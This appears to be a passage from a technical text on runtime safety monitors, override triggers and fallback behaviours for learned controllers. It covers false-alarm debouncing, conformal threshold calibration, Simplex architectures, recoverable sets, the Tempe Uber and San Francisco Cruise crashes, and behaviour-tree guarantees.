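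A common remedy is debouncing, which means ignoring a signal until it has lasted for a set time. Suppose that the override waits for five positive frames in a row. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance that five given dry frames all look wet is $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion, and such a run would turn up about once in 16 years of continuous play. The price is a delay of up to 0.25 seconds and a lower chance of prompt detection, since the first five wet frames all test positive with probability

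$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

In the other 23 per cent of cases the alarm is usually late rather than absent, because the count restarts after a negative frame. The average wait is 5.8 frames, or 0.29 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a swimmer but matters more for a car, which at 45 mph covers five metres in a quarter of a second.

### Why errors come in runs

The figure of 16 years is far too optimistic, because errors in neighbouring frames are not independent. Two frames a twentieth of a second apart show almost the same picture. If a patch of blue flowers looks like water to the classifier in one frame, it will probably keep looking like water until the agent turns away.

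If the false-alarm rate in the example stays at 1 per cent of dry frames, but each false positive has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another in the next frame, false positives come in runs that average ten frames.

| Errors in neighbouring frames | False alarms when one frame is enough | False alarms when five in a row are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11.8 a minute | one in about 16 years |
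| In runs averaging ten frames | 1.2 a minute | 0.8 a minute |

The table counts each run as one alarm. Debouncing removes nearly every false alarm when errors are independent, but only about a third when they come in runs. A longer wait would remove more, but to be sure of avoiding false alarms from the flowers, the override would have to wait as long as the agent might look at them.

Misses also come in clusters. A classifier with a 95 per cent detection rate could miss one wet frame in twenty, scattered at random, or every frame of one lake in twenty, perhaps because the water is dark. Scattered misses delay the agent by a fraction of a second, but if the classifier misses a whole lake, the agent drowns, however many frames the monitor examines. A test on randomly chosen frames gives the same score in both cases, so engineers need to count missed lakes as well as missed frames. The rain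 on the runway was an extreme example of clustered misses, since a single change in the weather spoiled the estimates for the rest of every run.

### Failures with a common cause

A single cause, such as darkness, can make the policy and the monitor fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose the policy walks into one lake in every 1,000 it approaches, and the monitor misses 5 per cent of lakes. If the two failures are independent, the agent walks into one lake in 20,000 without an alarm. If darkness causes both, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000, the same as with no monitor.

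The KAIROS agent's navigation policy and classifier used the same small images, so a poor image could mislead both. Separate cameras would not entirely solve the problem, because both networks can still fail in the same situation if they were trained on the same recordings. If nobody recorded a lake at night, for example, neither network has learned to recognize one.

One remedy is a sensor of a different kind. A real robot could carry a moisture sensor on its leg, which works in the dark and has no training set. Another is a detector simple enough for engineers to prove when it works. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design of this type for cars, Perception Simplex, which checks a learned driving system with a conventional program that finds obstacles by lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The program groups the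 lidar's measurements by their geometry. It provably detects an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle's height $y$ satisfies

$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program's settings. Obstacles further away have to be taller. Together with the car's stopping distance, this gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The proof covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, and it assumes that the lidar works. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues the learned driver used lidar as well, so a broken lidar would still be a common cause.

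The lidar program has no information about lanes, so it may stop the car for an obstacle that is safely to one side. A learned lane detector could supply this information, but safety standards keep unverifiable outputs out of the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues argue for an exception. They draw the software as a graph of dependencies between functions, and allow the safety layer to use a learned output only if neither that output nor the learned obstacle detector depends on the other, even indirectly. They rule out anything upstream of the obstacle detector, such as the step that preprocesses its images, because a fault there could corrupt both the detector and the program that checks it.

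The exception has a cost when lane detection and learned obstacle detection fail together. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane fault leads directly to a system failure, $f_2$ the same for an obstacle fault, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of failure is then

$$f_1 \;\text{(Perception Simplex)}, \qquad f_1 + f_2 f_3 (1 - f_1) \;\text{(Synergistic Simplex)}.$$

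If all three are 0.5, these are 0.5 and 0.625, compared with 0.75 for a car without a safety layer. Bansal and colleagues accept the increase because neither design offers a guarantee when both functions fail.

The important question is how often both functions fail together, which cannot be determined from the graph. Two functions count as independent if no path connects them, even if they use the same camera images. Glare could disable both, so their errors may not be independent.

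Bansal and colleagues tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator. They recorded the learned driver's actions on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle present, so that the car behaved as if the learned driver had failed to detect it. The safety layer braked for obstacles in the car's own lane, released the accelerator for those in the next lane and ignored the rest. They ran each system ten times in each situation.

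| System | Collisions per run, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 1 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 of 10 |

No system completed a route when the obstacle was in the car's own lane. Without a safety layer, the learned driver hit the obstacle every time. With either safety layer, the car braked to a stop, which ended the test. In a second simulator, nuPlan, the safety layer also sent the obstacle's location to the planning software, and the car got around the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

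The improvement from one completed route to seven is large even for ten runs, and it came without a collision. This supports the claim that learned information can reduce unnecessary braking. But Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles throughout, and they did not test a common-cause failure.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Most monitors produce a score and fire when it crosses a threshold that the designer must choose. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Conformal calibration, a statistical method, uses recorded failures to set a threshold that limits the probability of a miss.

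Sinha and colleagues begin with trial runs in which they know the aircraft's true position. From each run in which the network's error exceeds a set tolerance, they record the novelty score at the moment the error first exceeds it. If they have 99 of these scores and will accept a 5 per cent chance of missing a failure, they can set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If a new run fails, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of the old and new scores together. The monitor misses the failure only if the new score takes one of the lowest five places, which has a probability of 5 per cent.

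In general, with $n$ recorded failures and a chosen risk $\delta$,

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{fault}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \mathrm{TV}.$$

A miss here means the monitor has not fired by the first excessive error. The second term allows for rounding. The last term is the total variation distance, which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much failures in deployment differ from the recorded ones.

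Neighbouring frames in a run resemble each other, so they are not independent. Using one score per run avoids this problem because separate runs can be independent. The guarantee then applies to a run as a whole, and it holds for any neural network and any novelty score.

The guarantee assumes that the trial runs are independent and that deployment resembles them. Failures recorded in rain may be of little use for predicting failures in fog. If fog produces quite different scores, the last term could be close to 1, making the bound useless. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can bound this term tightly without further assumptions. The term disappears if deployment has the same mix of conditions as the trials and the trial runs use the same control system, with a supervisor that knows the true error in place of the monitor.

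The method also requires the designer to collect failures. To promise a total risk of $\delta$, the designer needs more than $1/\delta - 1$ of them, or the monitor will fire all the time. A 5 per cent risk requires more than 19 failures, and a risk of one in a thousand requires more than 999. A simulator can easily produce a thousand failures, but few teams would collect that many with a real aircraft.

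The guarantee does not limit false alarms. If the novelty score were unrelated to the network's errors, the threshold would still satisfy the bound, but the monitor would fire on about 95 per cent of ordinary frames. The designer has to find a good score first, and calibration then shows how sensitive the monitor must be. Sinha and colleagues report a low false-alarm rate for their score in the taxiing simulator, using orders of magnitude fewer samples than the network was trained on.

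Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, apply conformal calibration to a predictive monitor. The three work for a robotics company and tested their system only in simulation. A neural network predicts the probability that each action a robot is considering will cause a collision within about two seconds. A hand-written check then blocks any action it forbids, whatever the network predicted. They report that the network missed 14 per cent of collisions, compared with 21 per cent for a predictor built on standard video features and 52 per cent for a rule-based detector. They also trained the network to bring its predicted probabilities closer to observed collision rates, which reduced the average gap from 0.14 to 0.04. The gap matters when setting a threshold, because a limit of 10 per cent does not hold risk to that level if a quarter of the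 actions rated at 10 per cent lead to collisions.

The miss rates are hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues write that they chose each method's threshold to catch 90 per cent of the collisions in one data set, then measured misses in another. Even random scores should then miss only about 10 per cent of collisions, though with almost constant false alarms, but the reported figure is 88 per cent. Either the two data sets differed greatly or the measurement was not quite as described. If the sets did differ greatly, a conformal threshold fitted to one would have no guarantee on the other. Collisions made up about 11 per cent of the examples because Zhong and colleagues took their failures from a deliberately under-trained policy. A competent robot would collide less often, so a larger share of the monitor's alarms would be false.

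### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and a human operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
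|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the woman and labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 | Lidar labels her "other", vehicle and bicycle at different times |
| 1.5 | 44 | The system places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40 | Suppression ends; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
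| 0.02 | 39 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The system tracked the woman for 4.4 seconds before it recognised the danger. Every time the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or, when it had just enough data, that she would travel along the next lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The changing labels were a sign that perception had become unreliable. A monitor for such changes might have slowed the car several seconds earlier, though it too would have raised false alarms.

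Uber designed the system to delay braking in emergencies. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The fear had some basis, since other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times in about 18 months, although that count does not separate out cases of unnecessary braking.

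Uber's system debounced its hazard detections for one second while the car was travelling at 19 metres a second. After the delay, it would brake to its limit only if that would prevent the crash entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The delay made a crash with a real hazard harder to avoid, and the system would not brake hard once a crash was unavoidable. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

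A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the delay alone, so that the car braked from the moment of recognition, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35. With the increase in braking limited to 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than it had left. If the car had also used the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted afterwards, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

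The car also had a second monitor, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which used its own radar and camera but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars operated on the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which system's command took priority. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, since they come from the manufacturer and assume ideal sensors. Even so, the NTSB concluded that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

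Uber later moved its radars to another frequency, agreed on priority rules with Volvo and kept the Volvo system on. It also shortened the delay to check the effect, then ended the suppression altogether, and it let the car brake hard to lessen a crash it could not avoid. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. That is only weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary, because Uber had also changed its perception software and was testing at no more than 25 mph.

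## What the fallback behaviour must be able to do

By the time Uber's car in Tempe detected the emergency, the brakes alone could no longer prevent the crash. A monitor triggers early enough only if the fallback behaviour can still prevent the harm. The designer therefore has to know which states the fallback can handle before deciding when the monitor should trigger it.

### The failure set and the recoverable set

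The failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states that the designer wants the agent never to enter. Hobbs and colleagues describe the remaining states, which are allowed, with inequalities:

$$A = \{x : \varphi_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i\}, \qquad \mathcal{F} = \text{all other states}.$$

For a car approaching a wall, a single $\varphi$ equal to the distance to the wall is enough to define the allowed states. But the car can be in an allowed state and still be certain to crash, whatever the driver does. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph two feet from the wall.

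To exclude such states, designers look for a control invariant set, one in which the agent can remain for ever. If $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows $x$ after action $u$, and $U$ is the set of available actions, a set $C$ of allowed states is control invariant when

$$\text{for every } x \in C \text{ there is some } u \in U \text{ with } f(x,u) \in C.$$

The next state must also lie in $C$, so that a suitable action exists at every later step. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser condition, requiring only that the next state be allowed, $f(x,u) \in A$. The car two feet from the wall would meet this condition if its controller acted every hundredth of a second, since it would travel only about a foot and a half before the next decision. The looser condition causes no problem in the paper's pendulum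 experiment, where the software looks up to 100 steps ahead.

The largest control invariant set is the viability kernel, $K$. It contains every state from which some sequence of actions avoids failure for ever. A fallback behaviour is one particular way of acting, so it usually copes with fewer states. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the state after $k$ steps of the fallback $\pi_F$ from $x$, the recoverable set of that fallback is

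$$R(\pi_F) = \{x : \Phi_k(x) \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } k \ge 0\}, \qquad R(\pi_F) \subseteq K \subseteq A.$$

The states in $K$ but outside $R(\pi_F)$ are emergencies that a better fallback would survive.

### Computing the set in advance or simulating the fallback

For a simple machine, engineers can compute the recoverable set in advance. In the example of the car braking for a wall, the monitor only has to check that $2d - v^2 \ge 0$. Such formulas are hard to find for machines with many interacting variables. When a method does find one, the formula often excludes a large share of the recoverable states, so the override interrupts the policy more often than necessary.

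The alternative is to simulate the fallback during operation. At each step, the monitor predicts the state that would follow the policy's proposed action and runs the fallback forward from there in a model of the machine. It lets the action through only if the simulated run avoids failure. A simulation cannot continue for ever, so it has to finish in a backup set $B$, a small region in which engineers already know that the machine can stay safe:

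$$\Phi_k(x) \in A \;\text{ for } k = 0, \dots, N-1, \qquad \Phi_N(x) \in B.$$

For a car, the backup set $B$ might contain the states in which the car is stopped and clear of obstacles. A larger backup set takes more work beforehand but allows a shorter simulation. Simulation is also easy to adapt to changes. If the car takes on a heavy load, engineers can update one parameter instead of recomputing the whole set. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become less accurate as the simulated run gets longer, and that a run can pass the test even if it briefly enters the failure set between two simulated points.

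A monitor can allow for an inaccurate model by predicting a range of possible paths, but the range soon becomes wide. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, using simulations of a one-tenth-scale racing car. With exact parameters, their monitor left a neural network in control 80 per cent of the time. When the parameters could vary by 40 per cent, this fell to 37 per cent because the predicted range overlapped an obstacle more often.

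### A pendulum that its backup cannot save

Hamilton and colleagues trained policies to balance a pendulum, and counted it as a failure if the pendulum leaned more than 1 radian (57 degrees) from upright. With their constants filled in, the angle $\theta$ and the speed $\omega$ change at each step of 0.05 seconds as follows:

$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + 0.05\,(15\sin\theta_t + 3u_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.05\,\omega_{t+1}.$$

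The term $15\sin\theta$ is gravity pulling the pendulum over, and $u$ is the motor's torque, which can be anything from −15 to 15. The fallback pushes back in proportion to the angle,

$$u_F = -\frac{32}{\pi}\,\theta, \quad \text{capped at } \pm 15.$$

Three short calculations show what it can do from an angle of 0.9.

| Speed outward (rad/s) | Torque applied | Angle after one step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
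| 1.0 | −9.17 (fallback) | 0.911 | Swings back at the next step |
| 3.0 | −9.17 (fallback) | 1.011 | Failure |
| 3.0 | −15 (full torque) | 0.967 | Swings back at the next step |

The fallback succeeds from the slower start. It has no damping, so the pendulum keeps swinging from side to side, but it never leans more than about 0.92 radians. The fallback fails within one step from the faster start, even though the motor was strong enough. Two steps of full torque would have reversed the pendulum's direction, and the ordinary fallback could then have kept it within the limit.

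The cap of 15 has no effect in this task, because the formula does not output that much torque until the angle passes 1.47 radians. Inside the limit, the fallback never uses more than about two thirds of the motor's strength. At an angle of 0.9 radians, it can handle outward speeds up to about 2.2 radians a second, whereas full torque can handle about 3.4. Between those speeds, the pendulum fails because of the formula the designer chose.

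The monitor must therefore fit the fallback that will take over. If engineers calculated the safe region assuming full torque, the monitor would let a policy reach 0.9 radians at a speed of 3.0, then hand control to a fallback that cannot recover. Hamilton and colleagues avoid this by having the monitor simulate the same backup controller that the pendulum uses. Their monitor would step in before the policy reached such a state, although a hard shove could still put the pendulum there.

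### What counts as failure in the water

The KAIROS designers did not define a failure set for their Minecraft agent. If being in water counts as failure, no swimming state is recoverable, so the override must trigger while the agent is still on the shore, where stepping back would be a sufficient fallback.

If the failure is drowning or getting stuck, many swimming states are recoverable. The agent needs a shore that it can reach and climb, and enough breath for any time it spends under water:

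$$t_{\text{delay}} + t_{\text{surface}} \le t_{\text{air}}.$$

With 15 seconds of air and an alarm that takes a third of a second, this is easy to satisfy in an open lake, where holding the jump key brings a player to the surface. It may be impossible in a flooded cave. Getting stuck is probably the more common problem. An escape that only swims and jumps cannot leave a pool with steep banks, while one that can also dig or place blocks can make a way out. Whether the pool is in the recoverable set therefore depends on what the escape can do.

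### Hand-coded fallbacks

The F-16's ground-collision system has a single manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers could verify it before the system flew, and pilots recognise it from their own training. A related system for avoiding other aircraft has nine manoeuvres. Each can recover the aircraft from its own set of states, so having several lets the override recover it from more states. The override can also wait longer, because it only has to act when the last usable manoeuvre is about to become unavailable.

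A simple hand-coded fallback may not work. Musau and colleagues tested one that steered their racing car towards the widest gap between obstacles. It drove at no more than 0.3 metres a second and stopped if anything came within half a metre. Their monitor predicted where the car would go over the next second if it kept following the main controller's command, and switched to the fallback if it predicted a collision. They ran three main controllers in simulation, with and without this override, for five one-minute runs in each of 12 conditions. The conditions varied in speed, number of cars and whether there were obstacles.

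| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no override | Runs with a collision, override active |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network trained by imitation | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

These totals, added up from the collision rates that Musau and colleagues report, show that two of the controllers did much better with the override and the third did worse. All ten of the third controller's collisions with the override happened at the lowest speed with the smaller number of cars, a setting in which it had not crashed without the override.

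Musau and colleagues do not explain this result. The other cars drove at 0.5 metres a second, so a fallback limited to 0.3 may have put a slow or stationary car in their way. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same controller had no collisions at the same speed with more cars on the track. The fallback also used the same gap-finding method as this controller, so it could add little except a lower speed.

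The monitor tested only whether the main controller's command was dangerous, not whether the fallback could deal with the danger. Musau and colleagues based the one-second horizon on the time the car needed to stop, which is a rough substitute for such a test. They write that a much longer horizon eliminated the remaining collisions but made the fallback drive far more of the time. They also point out that another car can swerve too suddenly for any response to help. In traffic, whether a state belongs to the recoverable set therefore depends on assumptions about what everyone else will do.

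### Backups checked at run time

Sometimes the most capable fallback available may be a neural network, or a planner that solves a difficult optimisation problem, which nobody can verify beforehand. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) propose using such a fallback safely by having a trusted decision module check each backup plan the untrusted planner suggests before the machine relies on it.

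At every step, the main controller proposes a command, and the planner proposes a plan, which is a sequence of commands that begins with it. The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if the machine avoids failure throughout and would stay safe if it repeated the last command forever. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. The machine then carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command.

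If the decision module rejects a plan, or the planner crashes or takes too long, the machine continues with the rest of the plan that the module accepted earlier. Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that a machine that starts with a safe plan always has one, however badly the main controller and the planner behave. The proof assumes a correct decision module, a sound model of the machine and its disturbances, and accurate information about the current state.

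A module that rejected every plan would also satisfy the proof, but it would never let the main controller act. A second theorem therefore shows that the override never interferes if the main controller issues only commands from which recovery is possible, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

Mehmood and colleagues tried the method on simulated F-16s that start on a circle and fly towards its centre. Their untrusted backup was a set of neural networks that compress a drone collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. In the first stored plan, every aircraft flew in clockwise circles indefinitely.

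| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks unchecked | Closest approach with run-time checks (minimum 1,500 ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three and with fifteen aircraft, the backup was unsafe on its own, but adding the checks made the system safe. With four, both versions were safe, but the unchecked networs sent the aircraft on wide detours, while the checked system let them fly almost straight. In a separate test with twelve simulated robots, the module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and every robot still reached its target without a collision.

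The simulated aircraft obeyed the same equations that the module used to check the plans, so the theorem's most demanding assumption was automatically true. One module also checked the plans for all the aircraft together, so different operators would have to share their aircraft's plans. Checking may also be too slow. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds, while the system made a new decision every two seconds. The aircraft stay safe during a slow check because they keep following the stored plan, but the main controller loses control of them.

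### Learned fallbacks

Run-time checking needs a model and a definition of failure that a program can evaluate, but nobody has a good equation for some failures, such as sweets sliding out of an open bag. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) handle such cases by learning the failure set, the monitor and the fallback from camera images.

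They begin with a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers $z$ and predicts how $z$ will change after an action. A classifier, trained on images that people or a simulator have labelled, gives each $z$ a score $\ell(z)$ that is negative if the failure has already happened. A further network estimates a value $V$ that satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\},$$

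where $f$ is the world model's prediction. $V(z)$ is the worst score that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The fallback chooses the action with the highest predicted $V$, and it takes control when the policy's next action would bring $V$ below a small positive threshold.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested this method on a problem with a known answer, a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle at constant speed. From 250 starting states in which a perfect controller could avoid a crash, the fallback learned from images succeeded in 240, nearly as many as the 246 for one trained with the car's true position and the true rules of motion. This result depended on varied training data. When the world model was trained without any right turns, the monitor classified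 states as unrecoverable if only a right turn could save the car.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The learned override reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36 to 20 per cent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 per cent. In one recorded failure, $V$ turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the fallen blocks only at step 28.

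The last test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the arm spilled the sweets. They then applied the override to a deliberately poor policy, which had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the override and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one sweet fell out. A good policy spilled a single sweet in 15 runs whether or not the override was active, so the override did not interfere with it.

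The override also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a different tabletop. It failed with plain and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the plain M&M's, it started to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the world model recognised the object but mispredicted how it would move. If so, the same error affected both the monitor and the fallback, since both rely on the world model's predictions. The researchers acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurance.

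### What remains hard-coded

In the F-16's ground-collision system, engineers wrote the failure set, the trigger and the manoeuvre by hand. Black-Box Simplex leaves the planner unverified but keeps the definition of failure and the check hand-written. This loses little of the guarantee, because the proof never relied on the planner. Engineers still have to trust the model, but they can compare its predictions with measurements.

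In the latent filter, people supplied the labels and wrote the rule that compares $V$ with a threshold. The rule is useful because the learned policy cannot overrule it, and it gives engineers a fixed place to log interventions or adjust the threshold. The same override also protected two different policies and a human operator without retraining. But engineers cannot tell from reading the rule whether $V$ is right about an unfamiliar bag, so the evidence for safety is a success rate in tests, much as it is for the learned policy.

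Learned overrides are most useful where no hand-written alternative exists. No engineer has modelled the physics of the bag, and four spills in 15 runs is much better than 11, though that failure rate would be unacceptable for a car. Where a designer can define failure and model the machine, a learned planner with a hand-written check protects better than a learned trigger.

### When stopping is unsafe

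Most of these designs treat standing still as safe, but some machines cannot stop. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear air instead, and that a spacecraft can enter an orbit that does not intersect a nearby spacecraft's. A car can stop, but the traffic behind may hit it if it stops in a fast lane.

The car industry calls the intended end state of a fallback a minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition of SAE International's standard J3016 defines it as a stable, stopped condition. A driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to it to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the situation, the car may stop in its lane or leave the road first. The definition concerns the risk of a further crash and does not cover a person the car has already hit.

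That omission mattered in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver struck a woman who was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, the taxi had only just begun to brake when it hit her at about 19 mph. It stopped with the woman underneath, then started to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's driverless permits.

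In its November 2023 recall report to the US road-safety regulator, Cruise attributed the second movement to its collision-detection software, which registered the impact but classified it as a side impact. The car was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a side collision, but to stay where it was after a frontal collision with a person. Exponent found that a side camera still had the woman's feet and lower legs in view, but the system neither classified nor tracked her as a pedestrian.

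Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a scrape with another car, because a stationary taxi can cause a second accident. When a person is under the car, any movement is dangerous, so pulling over cannot avoid harm. The taxi had a suitable fallback, since it had already stopped and could have stayed where it was. The mistake was using an unreliable label to choose between two programmed responses.

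Wrongly driving off was also much more dangerous than wrongly staying put. A taxi that stops after a minor scrape blocks a lane and may be hit from behind, which its passengers would probably survive at city speeds, but a taxi that drives off with someone underneath can kill that person. When the software cannot rule out a person under the car, the taxi should stay still until someone has looked. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, a crash of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

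## Returning control to the learned policy

After a crash, a Cruise taxi with the revised software stays where it is until a person decides what happens next. Most overrides have to return control to the learned policy without human help, often several times during one task. A poor rule for returning control can keep an agent safe but prevent it from ever finishing its task.

### Re-entry loops and chattering

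If the only cave in sight is across a lake, the Minecraft agent may repeatedly walk into the water and climb out under the override until the episode ends. This re-entry loop can occur even though every component works as intended.

Chattering is a much faster kind of switching that happens when the agent is right at the monitor's threshold. At the water's edge, one frame may look like swimming and the next like standing on sand, so an unlatched switch could change controllers up to 20 times a second. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in safety filters. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations turn the safety constraint on and off, which makes the machine's movements jerky and wears out its motors.

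A designer can stop chattering by making the condition for the hand-back stricter than the condition for the alarm. This does little to stop a re-entry loop, because if the escape takes the agent ten metres inland before returning control, the agent can walk back to the lake in 2.3 seconds. The loop ends only if the agent does something different on land, whether because another controller takes over, because it has new information, or by chance.

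A loop can also be dangerous because an imperfect monitor may miss one of the repeated entries. If the monitor has a 5 per cent chance of missing each entry, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss over 14 entries is 51 per cent. The risk is smaller if misses cluster by lake, because a classifier that has recognised a lake once will probably recognise it again.

### Safeguarding subtrees

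Sprague and Ögren worked out when a behaviour tree with a learned policy avoids both danger and endless loops. In their tree, an emergency controller can override the learned policy, and a conventional, model-based controller takes over after a time limit.

In the proof, each controller is a function that moves the agent to its next state at each tick. The emergency branch has a success region $S$, where it lets the other branches run, and an initialisation region $I$ outside $S$, from which it must be able to recover. The failure set, which Sprague and Ögren call the obstacle region, is $O$.

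The emergency branch is safeguarding for a step length $d$ if it meets three conditions. Starting anywhere in $I$, it never enters $O$. It also reaches $S$ within a fixed time. Finally, $I$ surrounds $S$ with a border at least $d$ wide, so that among the states the agent can reach,

$$\{x \notin S : \inf_{s \in S} \lVert x - s \rVert \le d\} \subseteq I.$$

(The published formula leaves out the condition $x \notin S$, but $I$ lies outside $S$ by definition.)

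Their lemma states that if the emergency branch is safeguarding and every other controller moves the state by less than $d$ per tick, the whole tree avoids $O$. The other controllers run only while the state is in $S$, so a single step can take it no further than the border. At the next tick, the emergency branch takes over and returns the state to $S$ without touching $O$. The argument assumes nothing about the learned policy except a limit on how far it can move the agent in one step, so it holds even for a badly trained network.

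In the lake example, $O$ is the water, $I$ is a strip of shore and $S$ is the dry ground beyond the strip. The override has to act on the shore, before the agent enters the water. An agent that walks into and out of the strip forever satisfies the lemma.

### Why the tree needs a time limit

To guarantee that the agent reaches its goal, Sprague and Ögren use the model-based controller and the time limit. Let $S_{mb}$ be the goal region and $R'_{mb}$ the region from which the model-based controller reaches it within a fixed time. Their first theorem states that the tree is safe and reaches the goal in bounded time if the emergency branch's success region $S_1$ satisfies

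$$S_1 = R'_{mb} \cup S_{mb}.$$

The emergency branch then returns control exactly where the model-based controller can finish the task without causing another emergency.

The theorem does not require the learned policy to make progress, so without a time limit the policy could alternate with the emergency branch forever. Once the limit has passed, the tree no longer runs the learned policy, and the proof only has to consider the other two controllers. The clock has to measure the total time since the task began, because if it restarted each time control returned to the learned policy, a short loop between the policy and the emergency branch would never reach the limit.

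This solution requires a hand-designed controller that can already do the whole task, even if slowly. For the lake, it might be a planner with an accurate map and a route around the shore. The KAIROS team had no such map, and the random movement in its engineered agent would not qualify because it isn't guaranteed to find a cave by any fixed time. The theorem is most useful where engineers have a reliable method and want a learned policy to make it faster.

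### The hysteresis theorem

The equality in the first theorem is hard to achieve and check. The second theorem replaces it with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. A thermostat with hysteresis might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so it does not switch constantly at 20.

The emergency branch now has a small success region $S_1'$ and a large one $S_1''$, with

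$$S_1' \subset R'_{mb} \cup S_{mb} \subset S_1''.$$

The emergency branch takes over when the state leaves the large region and keeps control until the state reaches the small one. From there, the model-based controller can reach the goal without leaving the large region. From other states in the large region, the model-based controller might not succeed. Sprague and Ögren assume that the state then leaves the large region in finite time, so the emergency branch can bring it to the small region, where success is certain. Without this assumption, the agent could stay in the large region forever without reaching the goal or triggering an emergency.

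They illustrate the theorem with a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright. If the cart goes too far from the centre, the emergency controller brakes and sets a flag. It clears the flag only when the cart is almost motionless at the centre. The large region is thus the whole permitted stretch of track, and the small region is a point with a little tolerance. (Their analysis of the example gives the two regions each other's names, but the program works as described here.)

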